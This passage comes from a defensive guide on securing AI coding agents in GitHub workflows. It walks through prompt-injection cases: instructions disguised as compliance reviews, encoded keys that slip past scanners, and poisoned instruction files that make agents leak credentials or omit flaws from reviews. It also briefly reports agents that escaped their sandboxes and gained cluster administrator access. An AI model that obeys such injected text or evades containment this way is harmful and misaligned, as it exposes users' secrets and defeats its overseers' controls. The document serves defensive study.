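2. The harness sends the prompt to that address without a valid key.
3. The proxy adds the key to the request's authentication header, the field that tells the provider which customer is calling.
4. The request passes through a firewall, which checks that the provider's domain is on a list of approved destinations.
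5. The provider checks the key and returns the model's answer. The proxy records details of the exchange and passes the answer to the harness, which carries out any tool call it contains.

An injected instruction to print every environment variable now reveals no model key. Docker uses a similar design for its sandboxes and gives the agent only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. Anthropic also recommends the pattern and points out that it keeps credentials in one place and lets the operator log every request.

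The agent can still misuse the access, because the proxy adds the key to any request that meets its rules, whether the request stems from the developer's task or from a stranger's text. This makes the proxy another possible confused deputy. A misled agent could run up a large bill or send private code to the model provider. If the proxy also adds a token for the code host, the agent could post that code in a public comment.

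The proxy does prevent theft of the key, so an attacker cannot use it from another machine or sell it, and the misuse ends when the operator stops the agent. To limit the damage before then, the operator can restrict the proxy to the few operations the task needs and cap spending. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with alerts for unusual traffic or calls to services that the workflow has never used.

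The proxy should also remove any credential the agent supplies. Otherwise an attacker could get the agent to use the attacker's own key for an approved service, and private data might end up in the attacker's account even though the agent contacted only approved domains. For model calls, NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox strips any credential the agent sends before adding the real one.

Other services are harder to connect than the model because most use encrypted connections, and a simple proxy can forward encrypted traffic but cannot add a key to it. Anthropic describes two solutions. The first is a custom tool outside the container that makes the authenticated request itself, so the agent could call it to fetch a branch, for example, without handling a token. The second is a proxy that decrypts the traffic, adds the credential and encrypts it again. This proxy works with many services, but the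 operator has to install its certificate in the agent's container and make sure programs cannot bypass it.

GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between security and usefulness, since coding agents need compilers, scripts and much of the runner's setup. Its agents can read much of the host machine's file system, except for selected paths that are hidden. The proxy protects the keys moved into it, but a forgotten credentials file elsewhere on the machine remains a risk.

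### What Microsoft found in the Claude Code GitHub Action

Without a proxy, the harness has to hold the model key itself, but it can still keep the key from the commands it runs. A program normally passes a copy of its environment variables to every program it starts (its child processes), and the harness can remove the secrets from that copy. This is weaker than a proxy because the key remains in the harness's own process.

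Microsoft's June 2026 report on the Claude Code GitHub Action shows how sandboxing only shell commands can leave secrets exposed. The action ran these commands in a sandbox and removed secrets from their environment. It turned this removal on automatically when people without write access could start the agent. But the file-reading tool ran inside the harness's own process, outside the sandbox. Linux exposes a process's environment variables as a file, so the agent could use the tool to read the Anthropic API key there. Other credentials in the same environment were potentially exposed too.

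Microsoft's researchers tested this in their own workflow, with the cleaning turned on. They disguised their request as a compliance review and asked the model to alter the key before printing it. The model complied, and GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise the altered key. Depending on the workflow's settings, an attacker could have received it through a web request, an issue comment or the job's log.

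The researchers first asked a frontier model to look for flaws from inside the running job, without the source code, but it found nothing useful in an hour. They found the weakness after giving the model the action's code and directing its analysis. A test that only probes a running agent can therefore miss a gap between two of its tools.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128. The reading tool no longer opens some sensitive system files. This closes the route Microsoft found, but the protection depends on the list of forbidden files being complete. Moving the tool into the sandbox, or moving the key out of the process, would remove the need for a list. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, documentation for a project that uses Claude Code, warns that the sandbox setting covers shell commands but not the tools for reading, editing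 and writing files, so operators should check each tool separately.

### Masking and scanning what the agent produces

The weakest controls look for secrets after the agent has obtained them. Masking replaces a known secret in a job's log with a row of symbols. Secret scanning searches code, comments or commits for text that looks like a credential, such as a string that begins with the fixed prefix many providers use for their keys.

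GitHub automatically masks stored secrets in logs, but its documentation warns that masking is not guaranteed and covers only secrets used in the current job. An older version of its hardening guide explains that masking looks for exact copies and common encodings of a secret. If a maintainer stores several values in one structured block, one of them can appear in the log unmasked because it doesn't match the whole block. Masking also doesn't change the prompt, so the model and its provider may still have received the secret.

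A scanner usually searches for known key formats because, unlike the masking software, it doesn't have the values of the project's own keys. It can therefore miss keys in an unfamiliar format. GitGuardian found 113,000 DeepSeek API keys in public code in 2025, which it cites as an example of the delay before protection covers a new provider.

Masking and scanning are useful against accidents, when a key appears in its normal form. A misled agent can change that form first, as one did in Microsoft's test. Both controls should therefore be a final check on an agent that holds as few secrets as possible.

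### Comment and Control: one attack on three products

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published *Comment and Control*, which describes an attack that worked against agents from three vendors. Guan developed the attack with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Its name comes from "command and control", the channel that attackers use to direct compromised machines. This attack used GitHub as the channel. The attacker wrote instructions in a pull request or issue, and the agent published the stolen credentials in a comment, log or commit.

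| Product | What the vendor had protected | What the protection missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The model's training to resist injection | The agent could use any tool, and its process inherited every environment variable |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The model's training and safety instructions in the prompt | Text posing as a trusted section overrode the instructions, and the agent could read its own key |
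| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Training and instructions, plus cleaned shell variables, secret scanning and a firewall | Other processes kept their variables, encoding hid the keys, and GitHub was an approved destination |

The Copilot result is the most informative because three controls outside the model restricted the agent. Each handled the case it was designed for, but none kept the credentials out of the agent's reach. GitHub had removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell, but the shell could inspect the harness and an MCP server, both of which still had them. Before each push, a scanner searched the new commit for GitHub's token prefixes, but a simple encoding hid them. The firewall allowed traffic to GitHub because the agent had to push code there. The resulting pull request contained four credentials.

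The attack has preconditions. Guan notes that GitHub withholds secrets from ordinary fork pull requests, so an exposed project must have chosen a trigger or setting that supplies them. For Copilot, someone on the project had to assign the issue to the agent. That person would have seen a harmless request, because GitHub's normal view hides the part of the text with the instructions.

All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid for them. Anthropic rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10), paid $100, and blocked the command Guan had used to list running processes. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic also changed the documentation to say that the action is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. Google paid $1,337. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*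 reports that Google's fix added more safety instructions to the prompt and left the agent's tools unchanged.

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then used the product's own code to show that its designers had meant to prevent this exposure. GitHub reopened the report, called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and paid $500.

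Guan argues that blocking one command achieves little when other commands can read the same information. Projects should instead list the tools, secrets and network destinations that the agent may use, and deny everything else. A reviewing agent often needs no shell. Such an allowlist takes less work than a credential proxy and would have stopped the attack on Anthropic's action as Guan carried it out. It would not be enough for an agent that must run tests, since test code can read whatever its process can reach.

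Guan also complains that none of the vendors published a security advisory or requested a CVE, the public identifier for a known software flaw. Some projects pin these actions to a fixed version and may still run a vulnerable one. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* explains that without a CVE, automated scanners have no identifier to match and security teams can't track the flaw. As a partial explanation, the article says vendors have no agreed way to disclose prompt injection flaws because these arise partly from how a model behaves and have no complete fix.

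That explanation is weak for Anthropic's action, because an advisory could have listed the version that let commands inherit every secret and the later version that blocked a command. Copilot runs on GitHub's own servers, so its users had no version to upgrade, but an advisory could still have included advice to replace exposed credentials and check old issues for hidden instructions.

### How often secrets leak into public code

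Most leaks happen without an attacker. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public commits grew faster, by about 43%, to 1.94 billion. Keys for AI services accounted for 1.28 million of the secrets, an increase of 81%.

GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code in 2025 exposed a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for human-only commits. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, roughly the same as for human-only commits. Claims that AI-assisted code leaks twice as many secrets therefore apply to 2025 as a whole but were out of date by the end of the year.

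GitGuardian counted these leaks with software that recognises known key formats and uses machine learning to classify less regular secrets. It improved its filter for false alarms and reran it on data going back to 2021, so that changes in the software would not distort the trend. To identify AI-assisted commits, it looked for accounts belonging to AI tools and for lines in commit messages that name a tool as co-author.

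The comparison between AI-assisted and human commits has several weaknesses:

- Developers can remove the co-author line, so some commits in the human group probably involved AI.
- For much of the year, Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines, which gave each commit more room for a secret.
- People who use Claude Code may work on different kinds of projects, with more keys to leak.
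- The annual rate of 3.2% is slightly higher than the peak monthly rate of 3.1 secrets per 100 commits. An average cannot exceed its highest month, so GitGuardian must have calculated the two figures differently, and its methodology does not explain how.

The figures also cannot show whether the model or the developer introduced a secret. GitGuardian notes that developers decide what to commit and can ignore a tool's warnings. Either way, a scan before the commit reaches GitHub can catch many of these mistakes. A later scan helps only if someone revokes the secret, and often nobody does. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

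## Handling untrusted text and instruction files

Keeping secrets away from an agent limits what a stranger can steal, but strangers can still influence the agent's work through the text they send it. A project therefore has to decide whose text reaches the agent, what form the text may take and how much authority it carries.

### Checking text before the agent reads it

Input validation means checking data against rules before a program uses it. The simplest rule restricts who can send the data. Codex Action and Claude Code Action normally run only for people with write access to the repository, but maintainers can switch this limit off in either. Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 report from the security company Aikido, calls the Claude setting that admits everyone "extremely dangerous". In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always make it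 leak a privileged token, even if the agent fetched the attacker's text with its own tools instead of receiving it in the prompt. Codex Action is exposed only if the maintainers also weaken a second setting, which by default removes the agent's administrator rights.

Where a field has a fixed format, the harness can enforce it. An issue number should contain only digits, and a label should come from the project's own list, so that neither field can carry an instruction.

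Free text can at least have a maximum length. GitHub allows 65,536 characters in a pull request description, and Isbarov and colleagues used all of them in a "denial of wallet" attack, which makes the agent do expensive work. Claude Code Action resends the whole conversation at every step, so one pull request cost the project's owner $1.11 when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused. Maintainers can't lower GitHub's limit in the workflow file, so they have to add their own length check before the model call. This check will also reject some large but legitimate pull requests.

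The harness can also remove text that people don't see. Some Unicode characters are invisible, others change the direction in which text appears, and GitHub's normal view hides HTML comments. Attackers have used all three to get instructions past human reviewers. Removing them lets the maintainer and the agent read the same text, although some languages and emoji need the invisible characters. The harness has to clean every field that enters the prompt, including filenames. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in the coding assistant Windsurf that let an attacker put instructions in a filename.

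Finally, the harness can mark the source of the text, for example by putting untrusted text between special delimiters and telling the model to treat it as data. This is easy to implement, but it works only if the model does treat the marked text as data.

### Why valid text can still carry instructions

A pull request description can pass all these checks and still mislead the agent. For example, it might say that the security team has already reviewed a certain function. Such statements are normal, and a reviewer may need them, but a false one can steer the agent away from a flaw. No filter can remove every such statement without also removing information the agent needs.

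Google's repository for Gemini CLI had this problem. An agent there sorted incoming issues, and the workflow passed each issue's title and body through environment variables. This standard precaution stopped a stranger's text from running as a shell command, but the same text still went into the prompt.

Aikido's researchers tested the workflow on a private copy with test credentials. They filed an issue containing a plausible bug report, followed by text disguised as an addition to the project's instruction file. The agent, which had permission to edit the issue, then put its own keys into it. Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report. According to Daelman, the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies.

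Daelman advises projects to keep untrusted text out of prompts where possible, validate any that must be included, and treat the model's output as untrusted code. Daelman also recommends not letting the agent write to issues or pull requests. An agent that sorts issues then needs another way to apply labels, such as a separate job that accepts only labels from a fixed list.

### When a stranger's file gets the owner's authority

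The attacker in the Gemini case had to imitate an instruction file. In a pull request, a stranger can submit a real one.

Projects write these files to explain their conventions to agents, such as how to run the tests, so harnesses give them more authority than ordinary content. Isbarov and colleagues describe how Gemini CLI loads `GEMINI.md` as trusted project memory, Codex searches the folders for `AGENTS.md`, and Claude Code Action tells the model to "always read and follow" `CLAUDE.md`. When the job reviews a pull request, that file may be the stranger's version, which nobody on the project has approved.

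Training a model to distrust pull request descriptions doesn't solve the problem, because the harness labels the text as coming from the owner. A false instruction can also corrupt a review even if the job has no access to secrets.

The fix is to load instruction files from the protected branch, which only people with authority over the project can change. The agent can still review the stranger's version as ordinary content in the proposed changes, but it treats that version as the owner's instructions only after a maintainer merges it. The small drawback is that the agent reviews a pull request that improves the guidance under the old guidance.

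A harness could do this by replacing a list of known files, but the list would soon be out of date. During their study, Isbarov and colleagues saw the set of trusted files grow from Markdown documents to custom commands and tools in other formats. A more durable design is to start the harness in a clean copy of the protected branch and keep the proposed change outside the folders the harness searches for configuration. This covers new file types automatically.

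The same rule should apply to configuration files, which can be dangerous before the model reads anything. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code that let a poisoned configuration file run code before the developer saw the dialog asking whether to trust the project.

Loading instruction files from the protected branch is only as safe as the decision to merge them. If a maintainer merges a malicious file, every later run will treat its contents as the owner's instructions.

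### Live tests of four vendors' agents

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, software that tests attacks on real GitHub workflows, to measure the difference between the two channels. For each run, it creates a repository, installs a workflow, submits the attack, checks the result when the job finishes and deletes the repository.

The researchers tried eleven attacks, five times each, on five workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the open-source project Cline. They used the vendors' published configurations, except that they switched Gemini's workflow to the privileged `pull_request_target` event so that it would receive secrets. Every vendor's agent was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack.

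Six of the eleven attacks used instruction files. There were two designs, each with a version for Claude, Codex and Gemini. In the first, the file told the agent to publish a credential. In the second, the file came with a security module that had a subtle flaw, and it said that another team reviewed that kind of code. Claude followed the instruction and did not report the flaw, although it had found the flaw when the file was absent.

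The table shows how many attacks worked against each model, excluding denial-of-wallet attacks. Fewer text attacks applied to the OpenAI models because the Codex workflow doesn't handle issues.

| Model | Through pull request or issue text | Through instruction files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
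| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but seven followed the instructions in both instruction files. An instruction to reveal the Gemini API key failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models when it was in the pull request description, but succeeded in all five when it was in `GEMINI.md`.

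Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks through both channels, so a better model can help even when the harness makes this mistake. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed the instructions in both files. The researchers can't say whether capability, training or the vendor's own instructions explain the difference. Two attacks per model are too few to show a trend, and vendors have released newer models since.

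The results did not depend on the exact wording, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each channel, the researchers had another model paraphrase two attacks ten times each. All 20 paraphrases in instruction files worked, and all 20 in pull request descriptions failed.

The researchers also repeated two attacks with Claude Code on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, using workflows they wrote themselves. The attack through instruction files worked in all five runs on both platforms. The attack through pull request text failed on GitLab, as it had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face it stole the token in all five runs and corrupted the review in one. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent did not separate ordinary text from the owner's instructions, but they did not confirm this.

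Five runs leave a lot of uncertainty. When an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown rate, is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). An attack that failed all five times might therefore still work up to 43.4% of the time. It would take 73 failures in a row to bring the upper end below 5%. An attack that worked all five times might have a true success rate as low as 56.6%. The tests also covered only the attacks the researchers thought of, and the vendors may have changed their products after receiving the findings.

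### Which controls stopped the attacks

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Control | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| Don't save the checkout token | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four corrupted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, denial of wallet |
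| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four corrupted reviews, denial of wallet |
| Remove Markdown files from the runner's copy | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Token theft and a corrupted review through pull request text, denial of wallet |
| Stop the agent from merging | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, but a person must merge |
| The first three controls together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | A corrupted review through pull request text, denial of wallet |
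| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |
| The first three controls, for trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |

The researchers recommend using the first three controls together for projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions. This cheap combination stopped seven of the nine attacks and completed as many ordinary tasks as tool restriction alone. One of the two remaining attacks, the corrupted review, had worked only on GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models in the earlier tests, so a project could avoid it by choosing another model. The other, denial of wallet, worked on every model the researchers tried it on.

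Corrupted reviews are hard to stop by restricting the agent's permissions, because the attacker wants the agent to leave something out of the review. Taking away the agent's permission to merge helps only if the person who merges doesn't rely on its review.

Tool restriction also has a gap that these tests did not cover. Liu and colleagues found that an assistant without direct terminal access could still write harmful instructions into source code that a developer would later run.

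Running only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they came from outsiders. It would not help against a malicious instruction file already on the main branch. The filter also prevented one of the five ordinary tasks, and a project that receives most of its changes from strangers would lose most of its automatic reviews.

Removing Markdown files blocks instruction files but also hides legitimate documentation from the reviewer. Loading the instruction files from the protected branch should stop the same six instruction-file attacks without hiding any documentation, though Isbarov and colleagues did not test this.

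### What simulated tests missed

Many developers test agents in simulations, where a program returns made-up results for each tool call. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulated benchmarks with live results on the same 69 combinations of attack, model and task. On GitHub, 14 of the 69 attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark | Real attacks missed | False alarms | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
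| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu detected nothing, but they have the higher agreement scores because most of the attacks failed. A single accuracy figure can therefore make a useless security test look good.

The simulations missed attacks because they did not fully reproduce the GitHub runner. On a real runner, the checkout step saves a token. The simulated runner had no such token, so when a misled model looked for it, the benchmark recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it did not reproduce the sandbox and network limits that block some attacks on GitHub.

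Live testing also showed that one apparently serious flaw could be exploited only by someone who could already push to the repository. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested hiding instructions for a build-repair agent in the error message of a failing test. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, and the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code. The workflow never started from an outsider's fork, because GitHub does not supply the pull request details that the workflow checks for.

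The researchers don't fault the benchmarks, which other teams designed for different purposes. Adding a realistic runner to a simulation would narrow the gap. Until then, a maintainer checking whether a workflow is safe should test it in a disposable repository on the real platform, starting it from an account with no special access.

### Detectors and trained defences under adaptive attack

Developers can also try to make the model more resistant to injections, or add a detector that looks for them before the model reads the text. These defences often do well against a fixed list of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works.

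In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in this way. The original papers for most of them reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the 12 protect against users who try to misuse a model, and the rest against prompt injection. In the main automated method for agents, a program wrote candidate attacks, scored the results and used them to write better candidates. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break defences by hand.

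| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
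| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Attack success rates on a fixed list of attacks had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The tests differed between defences, so the table cannot be used to rank them.

The detectors failed because many successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, including one that presented deleting a file as routine company policy. A detector strict enough to catch such messages would also block many harmless ones. In a software project, it might block a genuine bug report about prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but found that adding more of them did not solve the problem.

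The attackers in this study had plenty of computing power, and the program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger may lack these advantages, but anyone can read a public project's workflow file, which often contains most of the prompt, and practise on a private copy. Isbarov and colleagues' software can rebuild such a prompt and try an attack directly on the model in under five seconds. The project's maintainers might therefore see only the attempt that works.

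### How often models give in

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public measurement, from a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hide this from the user in its final message. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

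Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at a rate of 2.51%, compared with 4.82% for agents that used other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

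Across all the models, the researchers found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between capability and resistance. A model's developer and training method seemed to matter more.

The risk to a pipeline may be higher or lower than these rates. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which makes an attack easier. But they also had to hide the attack, so the rates are too low for a pipeline in which nobody reads the agent's final message. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate.

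Vendors have since reported lower attack success rates for some newer models. In its analysis of Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

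Part of this improvement comes from software around the model. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that attack success rates fall to about zero when the company combines the model's training with injection probes and Claude Code's Auto Mode. A project that calls the same model from its own harness does not necessarily get this protection.

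TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, attacks hidden in content succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the version of GPT-5.6. Attacks that came directly from the user succeeded only about 0.05% of the time against one version. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, so their figures do not show whose model is safer.

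Results also vary by task, even for the same model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A project should look for figures from tasks like its own, with the same tools and safeguards.

### What a low success rate means over many attempts

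An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over 100 attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, if the success rate is 1%, and almost 10% if the rate is 0.1%.

Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 100 strong attacks on that model, which can be compared with the formula:

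| Attempts | Formula, starting from 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula overstates the risk here, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones and keep failing in the hard ones. It can also understate the risk, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure, and a new technique can suddenly make many situations easy to attack.

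The number of attempts also depends on how the project runs its agent. If anyone can start a run by opening a pull request, an attacker can quickly make 100 attempts, and automated attackers can do so across thousands of projects. Limiting how many runs an unknown account may start slows attackers down and makes repeated attempts easier to notice, but they can still practice on a private copy. A model that resists 99% of attacks is therefore useful as one layer of protection, but the rest of the system must still limit what a successful injection can do.

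## Separating the reading of untrusted text from the power to act

The main way to limit the damage from a successful prompt injection is to split the agent's job so that the component that reads untrusted text cannot take the actions the attacker wants.

### The model as an untrusted component

An operating system checks each program's requests for files and network connections, so it does not have to trust the program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model inside an agent the same way. The system's security should not depend on which model it uses or why the model misbehaves. An authorised person sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can expand what it allows. A reference monitor checks the model's actions against this policy. If the model attempts a prohibited action and the monitor blocks it, the system has worked. The model might also attack the monitor,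 so the monitor should be small and able to withstand hostile requests.

The paper gives two reasons to keep controls outside the model even as models improve. Requests in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that has to infer its own permissions can get them wrong. A model may also refuse an attack in one wording and accept it in another, whereas a monitor applies the same rule every time. Some researchers expect better models to make these controls unnecessary, since training can greatly reduce successful attacks, while outside controls take work to build and make agents less useful.

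The second reply is more convincing because an attacker can try many wordings. The first also applies to written policies, since someone still has to turn the ambiguous request into rules. The objection still has some merit where mistakes do little harm. A project might reasonably rely on a good model if its agent only suggests labels, but it should not if the agent can publish packages.

The opposite objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will escape any containment, and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident seems to support this. The agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access but shared a service for fetching packages. They got this service to make other internet requests for them and used its storage to pass messages between runs. They eventually gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them.

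The paper replies that the containment failed because it broke known principles. The restrictions covered direct connections but not requests made through the package service, so mediation was incomplete. This diagnosis is fair, but after any escape someone can point to a path the designers missed. Finding every path beforehand is harder, as the paper admits for containment that depends on large, general-purpose services. Its case for explicit rules is more persuasive. People can inspect the rules, and if enforcement is correct, removing a permission never allows an action that the monitor used to block, an assurance that retraining a model does not give.

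### Turning a request into a policy

The monitor also needs a policy, and deriving one from a request in ordinary language is still an unsolved problem. For example, "Fix the failing build" doesn't specify which files the agent may change or whether it may replace a dependency. Ideally, the formal policy would match the request for every action in every situation the agent could reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that no automatic procedure can check this with certainty, because the request can have several meanings.

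Existing systems usually use a language model to translate the request and do not validate the result. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defences, describes two examples. Progent uses a model to derive a policy from the task and update it as the agent works, while DRIFT uses one to plan the steps and check each action against the plan. If an attacker can mislead that model too, the monitor will enforce a bad policy.

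### A planner that never sees the issue

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides an agent into two models. The planner can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and the reader sees untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a maintainer asks such an agent to send the steps for reproducing the bug in issue 812 to the engineer responsible for the affected component:

1. The planner receives the maintainer's request and writes a plan, without seeing the issue.
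2. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It fetches the issue and stores the text in a variable, which the planner can refer to by name but cannot open.
3. The reader receives the issue with a narrow question, such as which component is affected. The software stores its answer in another variable.
4. The software looks up the engineer responsible for that component.
5. The reader extracts the steps for reproducing the bug, and the software sends them to the engineer.

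If the issue contains an instruction to delete a branch, the reader may try to follow it but has no way to delete anything. The planner never receives the instruction, so it doesn't add a deletion to the plan.

A stranger can still tamper with the data that passes through the plan, for example by naming the wrong component or describing false steps in the issue. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that makes the reader return an empty summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a worse case, in which an injection makes the reader quote private notes in a reply that was already part of the plan, so the notes leak even though the agent makes exactly the planned calls.

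The separation also rules out some tasks. If the maintainer asks the agent to do whatever the issue requires, the planner can't write a complete plan without reading the issue. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. In 5% of the office tasks and about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depended on what the agent read.

### How CaMeL checks where each value came from

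CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds checks on the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how CaMeL works. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs this program, makes all the tool calls, and attaches a record of origin to every value. Before each call, it checks the arguments' origins against a policy.

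Suppose the planner had used the reader to extract the engineer's email address from the issue. A stranger could have put a different address there, and a simple planner-reader system would send the message to it. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the issue, so a policy can block anything sent to an address from an untrusted source.

The same policy can block legitimate work. In the original plan, the software gets the engineer's address from the company's own directory, but it looks the address up using a component name from the issue. Under strict tracking, the address therefore counts as influenced by a stranger. The policy's author has to decide whether that influence is acceptable, and the right answer may differ between sending a bug report and sending a password.

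Tracking is also easy to get wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. In one, a program changes a variable only under a secret condition, such as a bank balance being below a certain amount. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the change happens. If it doesn't, the variable stays marked as public, although its unchanged value reveals something about the balance. CaMeL also doesn't track the loop that retries failed plans. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

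Python makes such gaps harder to find because several of its features make it difficult to analyse where information goes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) therefore recommends a smaller language designed for security. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that labels follow the data, but the proofs assume that developers label each source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

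### How labels combine

CaMeL's records of origin are a form of information-flow control, which labels data and limits where labelled data may go. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label lists who could have written it. In the system that Costa and colleagues describe, labels combine as follows when an agent uses data *x* and *y* together:

- readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), so only people who may read both may read the result.
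- writers(*x*, *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*), so anyone who could have written either may have influenced the result.

For example, if Ana, Ben and Chen may read a log and Ben, Chen and Dana may read a customer record, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of both. If a stranger could write to the log, the summary is untrusted.

The system can then allow a consequential action, such as changing a setting, only if everything that led to it is trusted. It can allow a message only if every recipient may read all the data behind it. The message policy alone doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits what an injection can leak.

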